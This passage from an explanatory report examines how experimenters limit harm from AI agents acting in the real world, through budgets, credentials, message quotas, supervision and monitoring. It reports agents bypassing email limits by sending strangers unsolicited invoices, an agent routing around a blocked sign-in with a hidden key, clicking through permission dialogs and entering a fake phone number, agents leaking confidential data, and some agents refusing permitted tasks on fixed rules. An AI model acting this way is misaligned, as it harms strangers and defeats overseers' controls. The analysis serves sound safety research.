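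Many of the refusals came from suspicion or from fixed rules. Minimax 2.5 concluded that the card was stolen, and GPT-5.1 advised the researchers to freeze it. Claude's browser extension cited a rule against entering card numbers into any website, even with permission. Claude Code found the draft of the paper in its working folder and guessed that it was part of an experiment. Of the three that donated, one asked the researchers to complete the checkout and another asked for confirmation before pressing the final button.

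An experimenter shouldn't count on this reluctance as a safeguard. As Cesarano and colleagues point out, a Claude model bought inventory for weeks in Project Vend, while every Claude agent in their own test turned down $5. Unexpected card details look like fraud, but an agent told to run a shop is expected to buy things. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent, assigned to grow a business, tried one payment method after another until a payment went through. The Stockholm researchers relied on the card's hard limit, noting that a rogue agent could cost them no more than $5.

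### Costs outside the budget

An experiment can cost more than the agent's budget, partly because of inference. In Bottleneck Labs' first run, inference apparently cost about three and a half times as much as the agent's only purchase. In the later run with seven agents, it cost $2,833.35, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026), nearly eight times the $359.80 the agents spent from their accounts. If the experimenter caps inference spending, the run may stop partway through a task.

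An agent can also commit its experimenter to later payments, most simply by overdrawing an account. etailment mentions overdrawn accounts in the seven-agent run. Bottleneck Labs reports a total of $1,740.20 left out of $2,100, which neither confirms nor rules out overdrafts in individual accounts. Contracts can create much larger obligations. Futurism's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* reports that an agent with a $21,000 budget set up electricity, internet and wholesaler accounts for a Stockholm café. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for a San Francisco shop whose agent had a $100,000 spending limit, and became the staff's legal employer. Andon Labs still owes the rent and wages if the agent runs out of money.

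Refunds are easy to overlook because the money first arrives as income. *A business with nobody at the desk*, Running Unattended's website, reports that an AI operates the business with $100 on a prepaid card. The business sells a $39 guide with a 14-day refund and had made no sales by the end of its second day. Suppose it sold 50 copies and immediately spent all $1,950. If ten buyers then asked for refunds, it would owe $390, almost four times its original budget. The prepaid card can't prevent this debt, and the person who set up the accounts may have to pay it.

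The agent can also make promises that someone else has to keep. During its 24-hour run, the GutCheck agent offered a subscription at $4.99 a year, so any buyer would have been entitled to the app long after the run ended. The agent later made the app free. Claudius's discount codes were promises of the same kind.

It isn't yet clear how the law will treat an agent's commitments. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports on a conference panel where the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. Those rules are little help when an agent promises a customer a price or a delivery date, because the promise involves no payment that a bank or card issuer could refuse. A large body of law covers acting for someone else, but it developed with human representatives in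 mind.

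## Credentials and the opening of new accounts

Unlike money, a credential such as a password is not used up when an agent uses it. It lets the agent act in somebody's name. If an agent publishes an app through a researcher's developer account, the researcher is the publisher as far as Apple and the app's users can tell. People who trust the researcher may trust the app, and the researcher has to answer any complaint about it.

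The harm that one credential can do is hard to estimate in advance. An experimenter can work out the most that $300 will buy, but the worst use of a login depends on everything the account can do and on who believes messages from it. An old account in good standing is more dangerous than a new one, because spam filters are less likely to block its messages and strangers are more likely to believe them.

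### Narrowing what a credential can do

The usual precaution is least privilege, a long-standing rule of computer security that a program should have only the access its task needs. An agent that checks whether Apple has approved an app needs to read the app's status, but doesn't need permission to delete the app or change the bank account that receives the sales revenue. Many services let an account's owner create a key with only some of the owner's permissions, and the service itself rejects any request that exceeds them.

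Experimenters can also give the agent separate accounts instead of sharing their own. This matters most for email, because many websites let anyone who can read a user's mail reset the user's password. An agent with access to a researcher's personal mailbox can get into many of the researcher's other accounts. With its own mailbox, the agent can get into only the accounts registered to that address. The experimenter can read the confirmation messages when the agent signs up for something new, and can close the mailbox without losing anything else. The experimenter still faces the consequences of what the agent does, though, since somebody has to agree to the terms of service.

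The last two precautions, expiry dates and revocation, limit how long a credential works. An expiry date makes a credential stop working on a set day, which protects an experimenter who forgets about it. Revocation cancels a credential at once. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how agents might come to support themselves financially. They write that today's typical agent relies on a human sponsor for its accounts, computing and means of payment, and that stopping it is trivial because the sponsor can shut down the process or revoke the credentials. Revocation works only for credentials the sponsor knows about, and it doesn't undo anything the agent has already done with them.

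Businesses take similar precautions. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents involving their models in 2026, Chapman of Grasshopper Bank said in American Banker's *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* that he had no plans to stop using released models. He stressed controlling the data, privileges and environments the models can access, and being able to reconstruct what they did.

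Least privilege is difficult to apply because the experimenter has to predict what the task will need. The GutCheck agent, for example, lacked the login it needed for a bank transfer. Researchers who want to know the most an agent can do have a reason to grant broad permissions, since a failure caused by a missing permission may look like a lack of ability.

### CRUX #1

Kapoor and colleagues' app experiment, CRUX #1, gave its agent a few separate accounts and very broad powers on its own machine. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, which supplies the tools and the loop. It had the Apple Developer account, a GitHub account for its code and privacy policy, and a Gmail account for writing to Apple. It also had administrator rights on its virtual Mac, where it could see the screen and control the interface.

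The set-up took about eight hours of people's time and $50 in model use. The experimenters then held two rehearsals that stopped short of submitting an app to Apple for review. Kapoor and colleagues report that when a command hung because macOS was waiting for permission, the agent took a screenshot, found the dialog and clicked "Allow". A permission prompt does not stop an agent that can click on it. To prevent this, Apple's software blocks simulated clicks on its most sensitive dialogs, including those for two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password).

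In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a simple breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times:

1. Someone had to deal with Apple's two-factor dialogs, which the agent couldn't click.
2. Someone had to log in to the Apple Developer account.
3. OpenClaw's background program crashed, and someone restarted it.
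4. The agent needed the team's approval before publishing the app, to satisfy Apple's policy.
5. The agent couldn't find the Apple credentials it had already received, and asked for help.

Kapoor and colleagues count only the lost credentials as a failure of the agent. They attribute the other problems to Apple's requirements or their own equipment, and acknowledge that classifying the crash this way was a judgement call. After the agent asked for help, a team member suggested reusing the earlier credentials and dealing with the two-factor request. The agent instead found an API key for App Store Connect, the site where developers manage their apps, in a hidden folder. It used the key to resume checking the app's status and never completed a sign-in. One account can have several working credentials, so an experimenter who changes the password to cut off an agent may leave it with a working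 key.

Apple requires a human to set up the developer account and to handle the public release. The experimenters set up the account before the run. To meet the second requirement, they prompted the agent to ask them before it published. That rule depended on the agent following an instruction, whereas the block on simulated clicks would have held regardless of what the agent did.

The agent was less careful with one of Apple's forms, where it entered a phone number reserved for use in fiction instead of asking the team for a real contact number. Apple approved the app, and the experimenters discovered the false number only when they later examined the logs. They had told the agent that it was under evaluation and that they would count unnecessary requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up a number. No spending cap or narrower permission would have stopped the agent from giving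 Apple false information through the researchers' developer account, because filling in the form was part of the task. Kapoor and colleagues now recommend monitoring agents in real time.

The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest went to checking whether Apple had finished its review. The experimenters had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of 30. Partway through the wait, without being told to, the agent began handing the checks to subagents (helpers that don't need its whole history) and keeping shorter notes. Its running cost then fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

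The low cost of building the app matters more for the risk of spam. Once the set-up exists, a hundred simple apps would cost about $2,500 to build and submit at the same rate, and nobody would have to check on them every five minutes. Apple's review was also fairly lenient. The approved app has a sound switch that does nothing, and a screenshot in its store listing has visible formatting errors. Kapoor and colleagues thought the risk serious enough to warn Apple's security team four weeks before they published. The developer account would be the hardest thing for a spammer to replace, because if Apple closed it, a person would have to set up another.

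The agent in CRUX #1 did not have to obtain an account, so its success is weak evidence that it could have obtained one. It also did not have to deal with a rejection from Apple's reviewers, and the experimenters had told it that it could leave CAPTCHAs to people.

### What an agent meets when it signs up

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to tell people from programs, often by asking the visitor to pick out objects in pictures. A person can usually solve one in a few seconds, but it can stop an agent altogether. Its weakness as a limit on an experiment is that anyone willing to help the agent can solve it without knowing what the account is for.

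In phone verification, a website sends a code to a phone number and opens the account only if the visitor types it in. This shows that the visitor can receive messages at that number, and it makes opening many accounts expensive if the website accepts each number only once. It doesn't show that the visitor is a person, since an agent with a working number can also read the code. Some websites reject numbers from internet phone services for this reason.

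To verify identity, a bank may require a photograph of a passport and a live picture of the applicant's face, or a company's registration papers and the names of its owners. An agent has none of these. It can use somebody else's identity with their consent, which makes that person answerable for the account, or it can use forged or stolen documents, which is a crime.

The number of accounts an agent can open may be limited by its time, its money or the identity it can use, depending on what the service requires at sign-up. Suppose an agent has $300 and 40 hours, and each sign-up takes ten minutes. If the service asks only for an email address and the agent has a supply of them, it has time to open 240 accounts. If each account needs a new phone number at $2, it can afford 150. If the service allows one account per verified person, the agent can have only one, in the experimenter's name, however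 much time and money it has. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an identity check is a much stronger limit than a small budget.

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers. The tasks include passing a "know your customer" check for a financial service and buying computing from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

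These tests use simplified versions of the real tasks, and AISI warns that passing one doesn't guarantee success against a real service. The 60% is an average over different tasks, so it isn't the chance of getting past a bank. AISI thought models of that time were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, partly because they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If four steps each had an independent 60% chance of success, all four would succeed about 13% of the time.

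Opening an account is easier than that in one respect, because the agent can often try again. With a 10% chance at each attempt, an agent that tries 20 services has an 88% chance of getting at least one account, again if the attempts are independent. A low success rate on a single try is therefore little reassurance. The AISI figures are also more than a year old, and models have improved considerably since.

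### Banned from LinkedIn

Some services admit an agent and later remove it. In July 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a company called HurumoAI with AI agents to investigate their role in the workplace, according to beSpacific's *My AI Agent ‘Cofounder’ Conquered LinkedIn. Then It Got Banned*. An agent called Kyle Law was chief executive alongside him, and others headed sales, technology and personnel. The agents ran on Lindy.AI, a commercial platform that gave them email addresses, phone numbers and accounts on Slack, a workplace chat service.

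Ratliff prompted Kyle to create its own LinkedIn profile. Briefly's *LinkedIn Invited My AI 'Cofounder' to Give a Corporate Talk-Then Banned It* quotes him as saying that letting Kyle operate there was technically "a trivial matter", since it could already send emails and make phone calls. Kyle filled the profile with a mix of its real work at HurumoAI and invented past events.

LinkedIn, which has a policy against bots, quickly banned all of the agents except Kyle, as Rock-Torcivia reported in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (2026). Kyle's account gained more than 300 connections. LinkedIn's marketing team invited Kyle to speak, according to TechStuff's *LinkedIn Loved This AI Agent. And Then They Banned It*, a podcast episode with Ratliff. LinkedIn then banned Kyle's account too, because Kyle wasn't a person.

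The platform eventually banned every agent, but it banned Kyle only after the account had reached hundreds of people. Closing an account removes the agent's access but doesn't correct what its contacts have already read. It isn't clear why Kyle lasted longer than the others, and with so few agents it may have been luck. An experimenter who relies on a platform to remove an agent therefore can't predict how long that will take.

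Ratliff told Kyle to sign up on a network whose rules exclude bots. The agents did not seek this extra reach on their own. A platform's rules help an experimenter limit an agent only if the experimenter intends to follow them.

### Wallets, and services that want agents as customers

Opening a cryptocurrency wallet requires no approval or proof of identity. A program picks a private key at random and calculates an address from it, and the wallet can then receive money. The program can easily make a thousand more in the same way. Qu and colleagues treat wallets as a necessary part of any agent that could pay for its own operation, because controlling the money requires a key, not a verified human identity.

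A wallet is useful to an agent only if the agent can spend what it holds. Qu and colleagues list OpenRouter and AI/ML API, two services that sell access to language models, as accepting cryptocurrency, and they describe cloud services that are starting to do the same. An agent could in principle buy inference and a server this way without a bank. Qu and colleagues also claim that the network's own rules give nobody a way to disable a wallet, but companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into money in a bank commonly demand identity checks. An agent with only a wallet still cannot pay a landlord or wholesaler who wants a bank transfer.

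Other companies, including Lindy.AI, have begun to sell accounts meant for agents, and the GutCheck agent had a card from another. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts and protects websites, announced that agents could open accounts with it for their users. Cloudflare said that an agent needs an account, a way to pay and an API token (a kind of API key) to put an app online. People had previously arranged all three.

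Cloudflare worked with the payment company Stripe to design a new procedure that lets an agent create a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, register a web domain and put an application online. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026) reports that no person has to visit a control panel, copy a token or type in card details, and describes the service as an open beta (a public trial). People still have to accept the terms of service, according to Neowin's *AI agents can now provision Cloudflare on behalf of their users*.

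Opening the new account still requires an identified customer. PPC Land's *Cloudflare lets AI agents open accounts, buy domains and ship code* describes a procedure that starts with a developer already signed in to Stripe. The agent gets its accounts on the basis of the developer's existing one, so the procedure makes opening accounts much easier, but only for an agent with a sponsor.

Access to a signed-in Stripe account used to matter mainly because of the money. With this procedure, an agent can also use that access to get a hosting account and a website at an address it chooses, and the experimenter is responsible for all of it. Each new account may come with its own token, and cancelling the Stripe login won't necessarily cancel those tokens. A list of the credentials the agent received on the first day would then be out of date, even though the agent had broken no rule and had used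 only a service designed for agents.

### Do identity checks keep accounts scarce?

The argument that credential requirements limit agents rests on the accounts agents most need to reach people and move ordinary money. The agent in CRUX #1 depended on a developer account that a person had to set up. LinkedIn removed every one of HurumoAI's agents. Qu and colleagues, who expect self-supporting agents before long, describe accounts that require an identity as a weak point, because an agent with plenty of money may still stop when someone closes the account it runs on. They recommend CAPTCHAs and human verification in sensitive settings to make fully automated participation harder.

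Qu and colleagues also argue the opposing view, that an agent turned away by one service goes to another. They write that agents can spread across providers and countries and pay from wallets, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". They base this on combining technologies that already exist, and don't report an agent that has done all of it. They concede that the difficulty of earning enough helps explain why no fully self-supporting agent exists yet.

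In two small cases, agents barred from one site turned to another. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent named Tom that wrote and edited Wikipedia articles, including one on Constitutional AI, until volunteer editors caught it and banned it. Tom then complained about the ban at length on its own blog. After bot detectors kept the GutCheck agent off Reddit and Product Hunt, it opened an account with TestFi and paid for testers instead.

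In both cases the substitute was much worse than the original. A blog post doesn't have the readership or authority of a Wikipedia article. GutCheck's paid campaign brought in very few users, while a popular post on Reddit would have been free. Services that check identity are often valuable to an agent because other people trust them or gather there, and the agent can't recreate that audience by signing up somewhere else. But for computing and web hosting, one provider's server is about as good as another's. Identity checks therefore probably limit an agent's contact with the public more than its access to machines.

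The difference between making unplanned accounts rare and preventing them entirely also matters less to one experimenter than to a government. If a barrier stops 95 of every 100 agents, 50,000 out of a million still get through. For someone running a single agent for a month, the same barrier cuts the chance of an unplanned account to one in 20, which is useful but not a guarantee.

Both views mostly concern an agent acting without a person behind it. An experimental agent has an experimenter behind it, who has usually passed the checks already. If the agent asks for a second mailbox or a seller's account and gives a sensible reason, the experimenter may well complete the identity check for it, and the account will look to the service like an ordinary customer's.

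## Email, invoices and other ways of reaching people

An agent with an account can usually use it to write to people, and of everything the agent is given, this reach depends least on money. Sending an email from an ordinary mailbox, unlike making a purchase, doesn't reduce the agent's balance. Most of the burden falls on the people who open the messages, which is why $300 of email could take up $16,700 worth of strangers' time in the earlier example.

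Sending email uses some inference. When Bottleneck Labs ran seven agents in business for three days, the entire model bill divided by the number of emails came to about $1 each. But the experimenters paid that bill, so it gave the agents no reason to write less. A person may hesitate to email 400 strangers because it takes hours and people may think badly of them, whereas an agent uses only run time, and any bad reputation mostly attaches to the experimenter.

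An experimenter can limit how many messages their own agents send, but not how many a person receives in total. Heute's *KI-Bots nerven mit Jobanfragen per Spam* (2026) reports that thousands of autonomous agents are clogging social media inboxes with offers of paid services.

### Ways to limit reach

A sending quota caps the number of messages in a given period. Mail companies set quotas partly to protect themselves, since other mail systems may reject messages from a company whose customers send spam. An experimenter can set a lower quota by routing the agent's mail through a small program that refuses messages above the limit. The program should count recipients rather than messages, because one email can go to 100 addresses. It should also limit the number of messages to each recipient, or an agent allowed 30 emails a day could write to the same ten people three times each.

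The program can instead check each address against a list of permitted recipients. This suits an agent that deals with known people, such as the one in CRUX #1, which mainly had to correspond with Apple and its own team, but not one looking for customers, because nobody knows their addresses in advance. Even people on the list may get too much mail. In the 24-hour GutCheck run, Bottleneck Labs found that the agent sent a great many emails to people who had the app through TestFlight, Apple's service for trial versions, and a sensible list might well have included those people.

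A looser rule allows the agent to answer anyone who writes to it first. Replies can still do harm. In Semafor's *How I jailbroke an OpenClaw PR agent*, an agent called Gaskell, one of seven organising a technology event under three people's supervision, offered a reporter an "exclusive" that it had also offered to others. When the reporter asked who the others were, Gaskell refused to say because its media list was confidential, but it gave their names and some of their emails when the reporter asked for its raw logs. A quota wouldn't have helped, since the agent needed only one message to reveal them.

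A person who must approve each message before it is sent can catch a false claim or a leaked name. This check is strongest when software holds the message until the person agrees. Mint's *Your wish is an AI agent's command* describes this arrangement in Muse, a consumer agent from Meta. A security system separate from the agent controls its internet requests and makes sure it consults a person before sending a message. The AI Village's approval rule is weaker because it is only an instruction. Approval is also slow. At a minute per message, someone would have needed almost 47 hours to read the emails from the seven-agent run.

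Read-only web access is meant to let an agent look things up without writing anything online. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers have found agents with this access posting messages anyway.

### Seven agents and 2,797 emails

Bottleneck Labs published its seven-agent run in September 2026. Each agent used a different leading model and had 72 hours, $300 in a bank account and an unlocked Mac mini. Each agent also had search tools, browsing software that could get past CAPTCHAs, a Stripe business account and an email address from the provider Inkbox. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The experimenters had already removed many of the obstacles an agent meets when signing up for services.

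The seven agents earned nothing, apart from $5 that one paid itself. They sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became a user. They spent $359.80 of their combined $2,100, or about 17%. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one, running on a model called Muse 1.2, slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

Some agents looked for customers in ways that bothered few people. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours, sent 20 messages and got no replies. According to etailment, it also spent $58 on advertising, which brought 48 unique visitors and one $19 order that the customer never paid for. Most of those visitors were probably bots, since Bottleneck Labs counts only 11 genuine visitors for all seven agents. The Muse 1.2 agent started a CV-writing service. After spam filters blocked the agent, it ordered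 6,000 fake page views from a free trial of a bot-traffic service, which inflated its figures.

### From email to invoices

The agent running on Qwen 3.8, a model from Alibaba, set up a business called CodeProbe that checked public code on GitHub. It wrote several free reports and emailed them to the code's owners to try to sell them a more thorough audit. It sent so many emails that it reached Inkbox's limit on outgoing mail. The agent then bought a subscription to Mailjet, another mailing service, and sent 113 more emails before Mailjet temporarily blocked its account.

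The agent next used its Stripe account, which let it take payments. Stripe also emails customers when a business issues them an invoice. In its recorded reasoning, the agent described invoices as "a delivery mechanism I fully control" and noted that its email limits didn't apply to them. It issued 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each, to people who had ordered nothing. The invoices totaled $12,350, about 41 times the agent's starting balance.

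A spending cap could have prevented only one of these steps, the purchase of the Mailjet subscription. Issuing an invoice costs nothing, so an agent with no money could have sent the same 50. If it couldn't have paid for Mailjet, it might have started sending invoices sooner.

The agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive. It reasoned that the recipients had already received a free audit, so billing them for a deeper one was "a legitimate sales action". It also saw Stripe as "a legitimate workaround for delivery". A business can follow up a free sample by offering to sell something better, but an invoice implies that the customer has already agreed to pay. The agent might have carried out the audit for anyone who paid, but a person who paid by mistake would still have bought something they didn't want.

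The agent on Grok 4.5, a model from xAI, decided that rewriting CVs would bring in money fastest and set up a service called ApplyBoost. It collected 373 email addresses from a "Who wants to be hired?" thread on the discussion site Hacker News, where programmers advertise that they are available for work. It emailed those people a free keyword check and an offer of a paid rewrite. Bottleneck Labs also gives a figure of about 780 addresses from more than one Hacker News thread. This presumably includes the 373, though the company doesn't explain how the two counts are related.

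The job seekers had published their addresses so that employers could write to them, and they had good reason to open any message that seemed to be about work. One reported getting about three ApplyBoost emails a day. When the agent reached a limit at Resend, a mailing service that isn't on the company's list of supplied tools, it too began to use Stripe invoices and noted that this "bypasses our email!" Its invoices totaled only $81.

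The experimenters learned about the spam because strangers complained. Their software recorded every message and every step of the agents' reasoning, but they stopped the Qwen agent only after seeing emails from people who objected. Recipients of the Grok agent's emails had replied "STOP" and "stop spamming me", and one had started a public thread on Hacker News to ask who else was getting them. The experimenters stopped that agent too once they knew. The detection delay (the time between a harmful act and the experimenter noticing and stopping it) therefore depended partly on how quickly strangers complained.

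### What the agents attempted and what they caused

The two agents billed strangers for a total of $12,431. Bottleneck Labs voided all the invoices, disabled the email accounts and reported no revenue from customers, so it seems nobody paid.

The harm was mostly lost time and annoyance. At the earlier figures of ten seconds an email and $20 an hour, the 2,797 emails took up just under eight hours of people's time, worth about $155. An invoice takes longer to deal with because the recipient has to work out whether they owe the money. If each of the Qwen agent's 50 invoices took ten minutes, together they took up slightly more time than all the emails, a little over eight hours, worth about $167.

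This is a small fraction of $12,431, but the experimenters deserve little credit for the difference, which depended on 50 strangers being careful until someone cancelled the invoices. The average invoice was for $247, so two payments would have cost the recipients $494 between them, more than the agent's entire starting balance. The experimenters would have had to refund that money, because cancelling the unpaid invoices wouldn't have returned it.

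An agent can also create a debt for the experimenter by sending a message. Semafor reports that another agent on Gaskell's team lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval.

etailment reports that Bottleneck Labs will carry out its future experiments only in simulated environments. This protects strangers completely as long as the simulation stays closed, but the experimenters will no longer learn how real customers and mail providers respond.

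### Thank-you notes from the AI Village

The AI Village got into trouble over far fewer emails. On Christmas Day 2025, its agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. One of them, running on Claude Opus 4.5, emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. The email was signed with the names of the model and the project, and a notice at the bottom warned that conversations with the system were public. Pike wrote on the social network Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

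Willison (2025) reconstructed the incident in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, using the detailed transcripts that the Village's public replay page loads into each viewer's browser. Willison saved everything the page loaded and had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, pick out the entries about Pike. They showed that the agent had found Pike's email address through a public record of changes to Go's code. It then wrote the message in Gmail over several short sessions and sent it about six minutes after it first reported having the address.

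Pike was the third person the agent had thanked that morning, after the programming-language designers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, and it was already looking for a fourth. Willison also found a thank-you note from the GPT-5.2 agent to the Carpentries, an educational non-profit. Neither he nor AI Village gives a total for December. The roughly 300 emails they both mention came from earlier projects, in which Claude agents wrote to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Only dozens of those emails arrived, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Most of the 300 contained made-up claims, such as partnerships with charities.

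If each took ten seconds to read, the three thank-you notes to programmers took up half a minute in total. Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, replied to Willison that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but that people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. Pike was angry that AI companies were spending enormous sums and damaging society while their machines thanked him for simple software. A calculation based on reading time leaves out this kind of harm, and a quota would have had to be close to zero to prevent it.

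Willison objected to the lack of human review. The team had already written about the false claims in the earlier emails, but he thought this missed the point because agents will obviously make mistakes. He believed only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also criticised the team for naming the sender "Claude Opus 4.5", since some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

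Binksmith explained that the agents had email accounts so that the team could see how well they handled real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. The team changed the agents' prompt to rule out unsolicited emails and also messaged them the new rule. He conceded that the team should probably have done this sooner, when the agents began writing to organisations during their project on poverty. When he replied, the agents were following the rule.

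Willison at first thought the instruction was a poor solution, because the team could have disabled the agents' mail accounts. He then realised that disabling the accounts wouldn't be enough without the instruction, because an agent with unrestricted use of a computer could open a browser and register for free webmail elsewhere.

The Village's current approval rule lets a reviewer consider things that a quota can't cover, but the reviewer has to predict how the recipient will feel. A team that expected people to like thank-you notes might have approved the one to Pike.

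### Quotas on each channel, or one limit on all of them

Quotas on single channels worked as their providers intended. Inkbox's limit held, and Mailjet's block stopped the mailing there. After reaching the Inkbox limit, the Qwen agent sent 113 more emails and 50 invoices, probably far fewer than it would have sent with an unlimited mailbox. If the only concern is wasted time, slowing an agent down this much is worthwhile.

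The quotas pushed the agent from email to invoices, which could each do more harm. People can easily ignore an advertisement, while an invoice may frighten them or get them to pay. So although the quotas reduced the number of messages, the total possible harm may well have gone up.

An experimenter who wants a quota for every channel also has to identify them all. Stripe would appear on most lists only as a way to receive money, but an agent can also use it to write to strangers. Many other ordinary services, such as shared documents and calendar invitations, can also put text the agent chooses into somebody's inbox.

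An agent can also reach people by asking someone else to post for it. During the GutCheck run, the agent asked Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, whether it could mention the app on the group's forum. He agreed, but a bot check stopped the agent from posting. According to Bottleneck Labs, the agent then emailed Roberts again to ask him to post on its behalf, and he agreed to that too. A quota on the agent's own forum posts would not have counted a post that Roberts made for it.

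Only two of the seven agents are known to have turned to invoices, so an agent that reaches a quota won't always look for another route. But those two cases show that separate quotas for each channel don't limit an agent's total reach. Only a limit across all channels does. That limit should count the people an agent contacts uninvited, whether by email, invoice, comment or calendar invitation. Public posts need separate approval, because nobody knows beforehand how many people will read them.

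A limit on the total number of messages an agent sends is easy to write into a prompt, and one sentence can cover channels the experimenter never thought of, but it works only if the agent obeys it. Enforcing the limit with software is harder. All outgoing messages have to pass through one program that counts them, and the agent must have no other way to send anything. An unrestricted browser breaks this condition, because the agent can send messages through any website with a contact form. The experimenter can allow only chosen websites, but the agent then has less of the freedom that an open-world evaluation is supposed to test.

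A low overall limit also makes it practical for a person to approve first messages. If each of the seven agents had been limited to contacting ten new people a day, they would have reached at most 210 people in three days. Someone spending a minute on each first message could have checked them all in three and a half hours, and would have had a chance to stop the Qwen agent at its first invoice.

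## Run time, supervision and stopping

An experimenter can end a run at a time fixed in advance or as soon as somebody notices a problem. A fixed end time works even if nobody is watching, but the agent may have been doing harm for days before then. The amount of harm depends on how fast the agent acts and how closely people monitor it.

### Ways to limit a run

A wall-clock limit caps the time elapsed since the start of the run. It is the easiest limit to enforce, because a timer on another machine can shut down the agent's loop. But it doesn't measure how much the agent does. In a 72-hour run, one agent may sit idle for two days while another runs 20 subagents at once.

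A token limit caps how much text the model can read and write. If the count includes subagents, an agent can't get around the limit by splitting up its work, and the limit also caps the inference cost. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, describes test runs with limits on both tokens and time. METR checks afterwards whether the token limit was high enough, because an agent that ran out of tokens can look like one that lacked the ability.

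A limit on actions caps the number of clicks, commands and other uses of the agent's tools. Such a limit is more closely tied to the agent's effects on the outside world, which all happen through its tools. However, a single command can start a script that sends 1,000 emails, so the experimenter also needs to count messages as they leave the machine.

Experimenters can also divide an agent's run time into sessions. The AI Village runs its agents from 9am to 5pm on weekdays, so people have 16 hours overnight to read the day's logs before the agents resume.

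### Detection delay

The harm an agent does before somebody stops it is roughly

*H* ≈ *a* × *d* × *h*

where *a* is the number of harmful acts per hour, *d* is the detection delay in hours and *h* is the average harm of each act.

Suppose an agent that runs day and night starts sending 60 emails an hour that contain a false claim, and someone reads its logs once a day. If the problem is equally likely to start at any time, the next check comes 12 hours later on average, after 720 emails, and at worst 24 hours later, after 1,440. A monitoring program that stops the agent within five minutes would limit the number to five.

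If the person reading the logs has only an even chance of spotting the problem at each daily check, the average delay rises to 36 hours and the number of emails to 2,160, the same as if a reader who never missed the problem checked every three days. A wall-clock limit helps because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. If the run ends ten hours after the problem starts, the agent can't send more than 600 of these emails.

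Halving the rate of an agent's harmful acts reduces harm as much as halving the delay in stopping it, and a quota often costs less than keeping someone on call. Some bursts of activity are also too quick for a person to interrupt. Rock-Torcivia reports that at HurumoAI, Evan Ratliff's company of AI agents, one agent sent the human intern 11 messages in one minute to ask how work was going. A limit on messages per minute would have prevented most of them.

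### Approving every action, or checking once a day

*Managing risks of our own work* (2023), by ARC Evals (later METR), describes much closer supervision. A person supervised every run and approved each action the agent took while browsing the web. Outside the browser, supervisors sometimes let an agent take several steps before checking again, mostly when the work was routine or low-risk. They had instructions not to continue if the agent was about to do anything unethical or illegal, or interact with someone who hadn't consented. To study such behaviour, as in a test of targeted phishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person), the experimenter simulated the victim's replies.

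A supervisor who must approve actions in advance can stop any harm they recognise before it happens, but this takes a lot of labour. If each of the AI Village's 27 agents had its own supervisor, the team would need 27 people for eight hours a day.

ARC Evals acknowledged that an agent might disguise a harmful action. The team was confident in its oversight because its evaluations strongly indicated that the agents couldn't find and exploit gaps in it, or effectively hide what they were doing. ARC Evals added that this might change as models improved, and expected capability evaluations to show when more care was needed. This plan is reasonable as long as the evaluations detect the ability to hide actions before an agent uses it, but an agent with that ability might also hide it from the evaluators.

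In CRUX #1, the app experiment, people checked on the agent daily. Kapoor and colleagues say the checks were meant to catch silent stalls, when the agent stopped making progress without telling anyone. Daily checks suit that purpose, since a stalled agent mostly wastes time. They are much less useful against a mistake like the made-up phone number. The agent took only 45 minutes to build the app and submit it to Apple, so the next daily check would probably have come after the false number was sent.

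Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding an automated monitor, such as a second agent that reads the first one's actions as they happen and flags anything unusual. They think it could have caught the phone number sooner, as well as the AI Village's attempts to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Logs of long runs may contain hundreds of millions of tokens, which a program can keep up with better than a person can, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that even automated analysis may miss things. They argue from past incidents, so it is uncertain how much a monitor would catch in practice.

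If a monitor only raises an alarm, the agent keeps acting until somebody responds. If it flags the false emails in the example at 2am and the experimenter sees the alert at 8am, the agent will have sent another 360. A monitor that can pause the agent avoids this delay, but it also causes some unnecessary interruptions. If an agent takes 2,000 harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, it pauses the run 20 times a day. These pauses are a nuisance, but they are easier to fix than sent emails, because a person can restart the agent but can't recall the emails.

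### Conversations and scripts that don't end

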